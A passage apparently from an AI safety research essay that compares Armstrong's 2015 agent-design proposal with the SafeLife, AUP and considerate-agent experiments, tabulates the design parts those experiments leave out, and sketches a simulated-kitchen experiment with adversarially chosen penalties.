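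### Parts of the 2015 design that these experiments leave out

The SafeLife agent resembles B in one respect, because its learning algorithm receives the task reward and the penalty as a single number. Most of the other parts of Armstrong's design are missing:

| Part of the design | Closest experiment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A designs B without knowing u | None | People designed every agent |
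| B can't tell u from w | SafeLife | Nobody tried to disguise the penalty as part of the task |
| C picks the w that harms u most | Random functions in AUP | The functions were not hostile |
| w is permanent | SafeLife, where λ only rises | Nobody removed the penalty and trained the agent further |
| B's restraint survives greater ability | Yang and colleagues' stronger assistants | The assistants could not change themselves or build others |

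The functions added in these experiments are also milder than w. AUP penalises changes to what is achievable, and the considerate agent's added function describes what other agents value, whereas Armstrong's w is meant as a threat. Good results with a helpful added function don't show that a harmful one would lead A to build a restrained B.

A small experiment could test that. Researchers could give the simulated kitchen ten possible meals, draw one at random as u, and have program A choose a rule for B before it learns which meal was drawn. The options might include a maximiser, quantilisers with different shares, and a rule that ignores v. Program C would then search the candidate set for the worst w against each rule.

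Armstrong's idea would fail this test if A chose the maximiser, the B that ignores v, or a quantiliser that left the kitchen in as bad a state as the maximiser did. If the idea passed, the researchers could give B more ingredients and tools, or train it further on u alone, and check whether it still left the kitchen usable.
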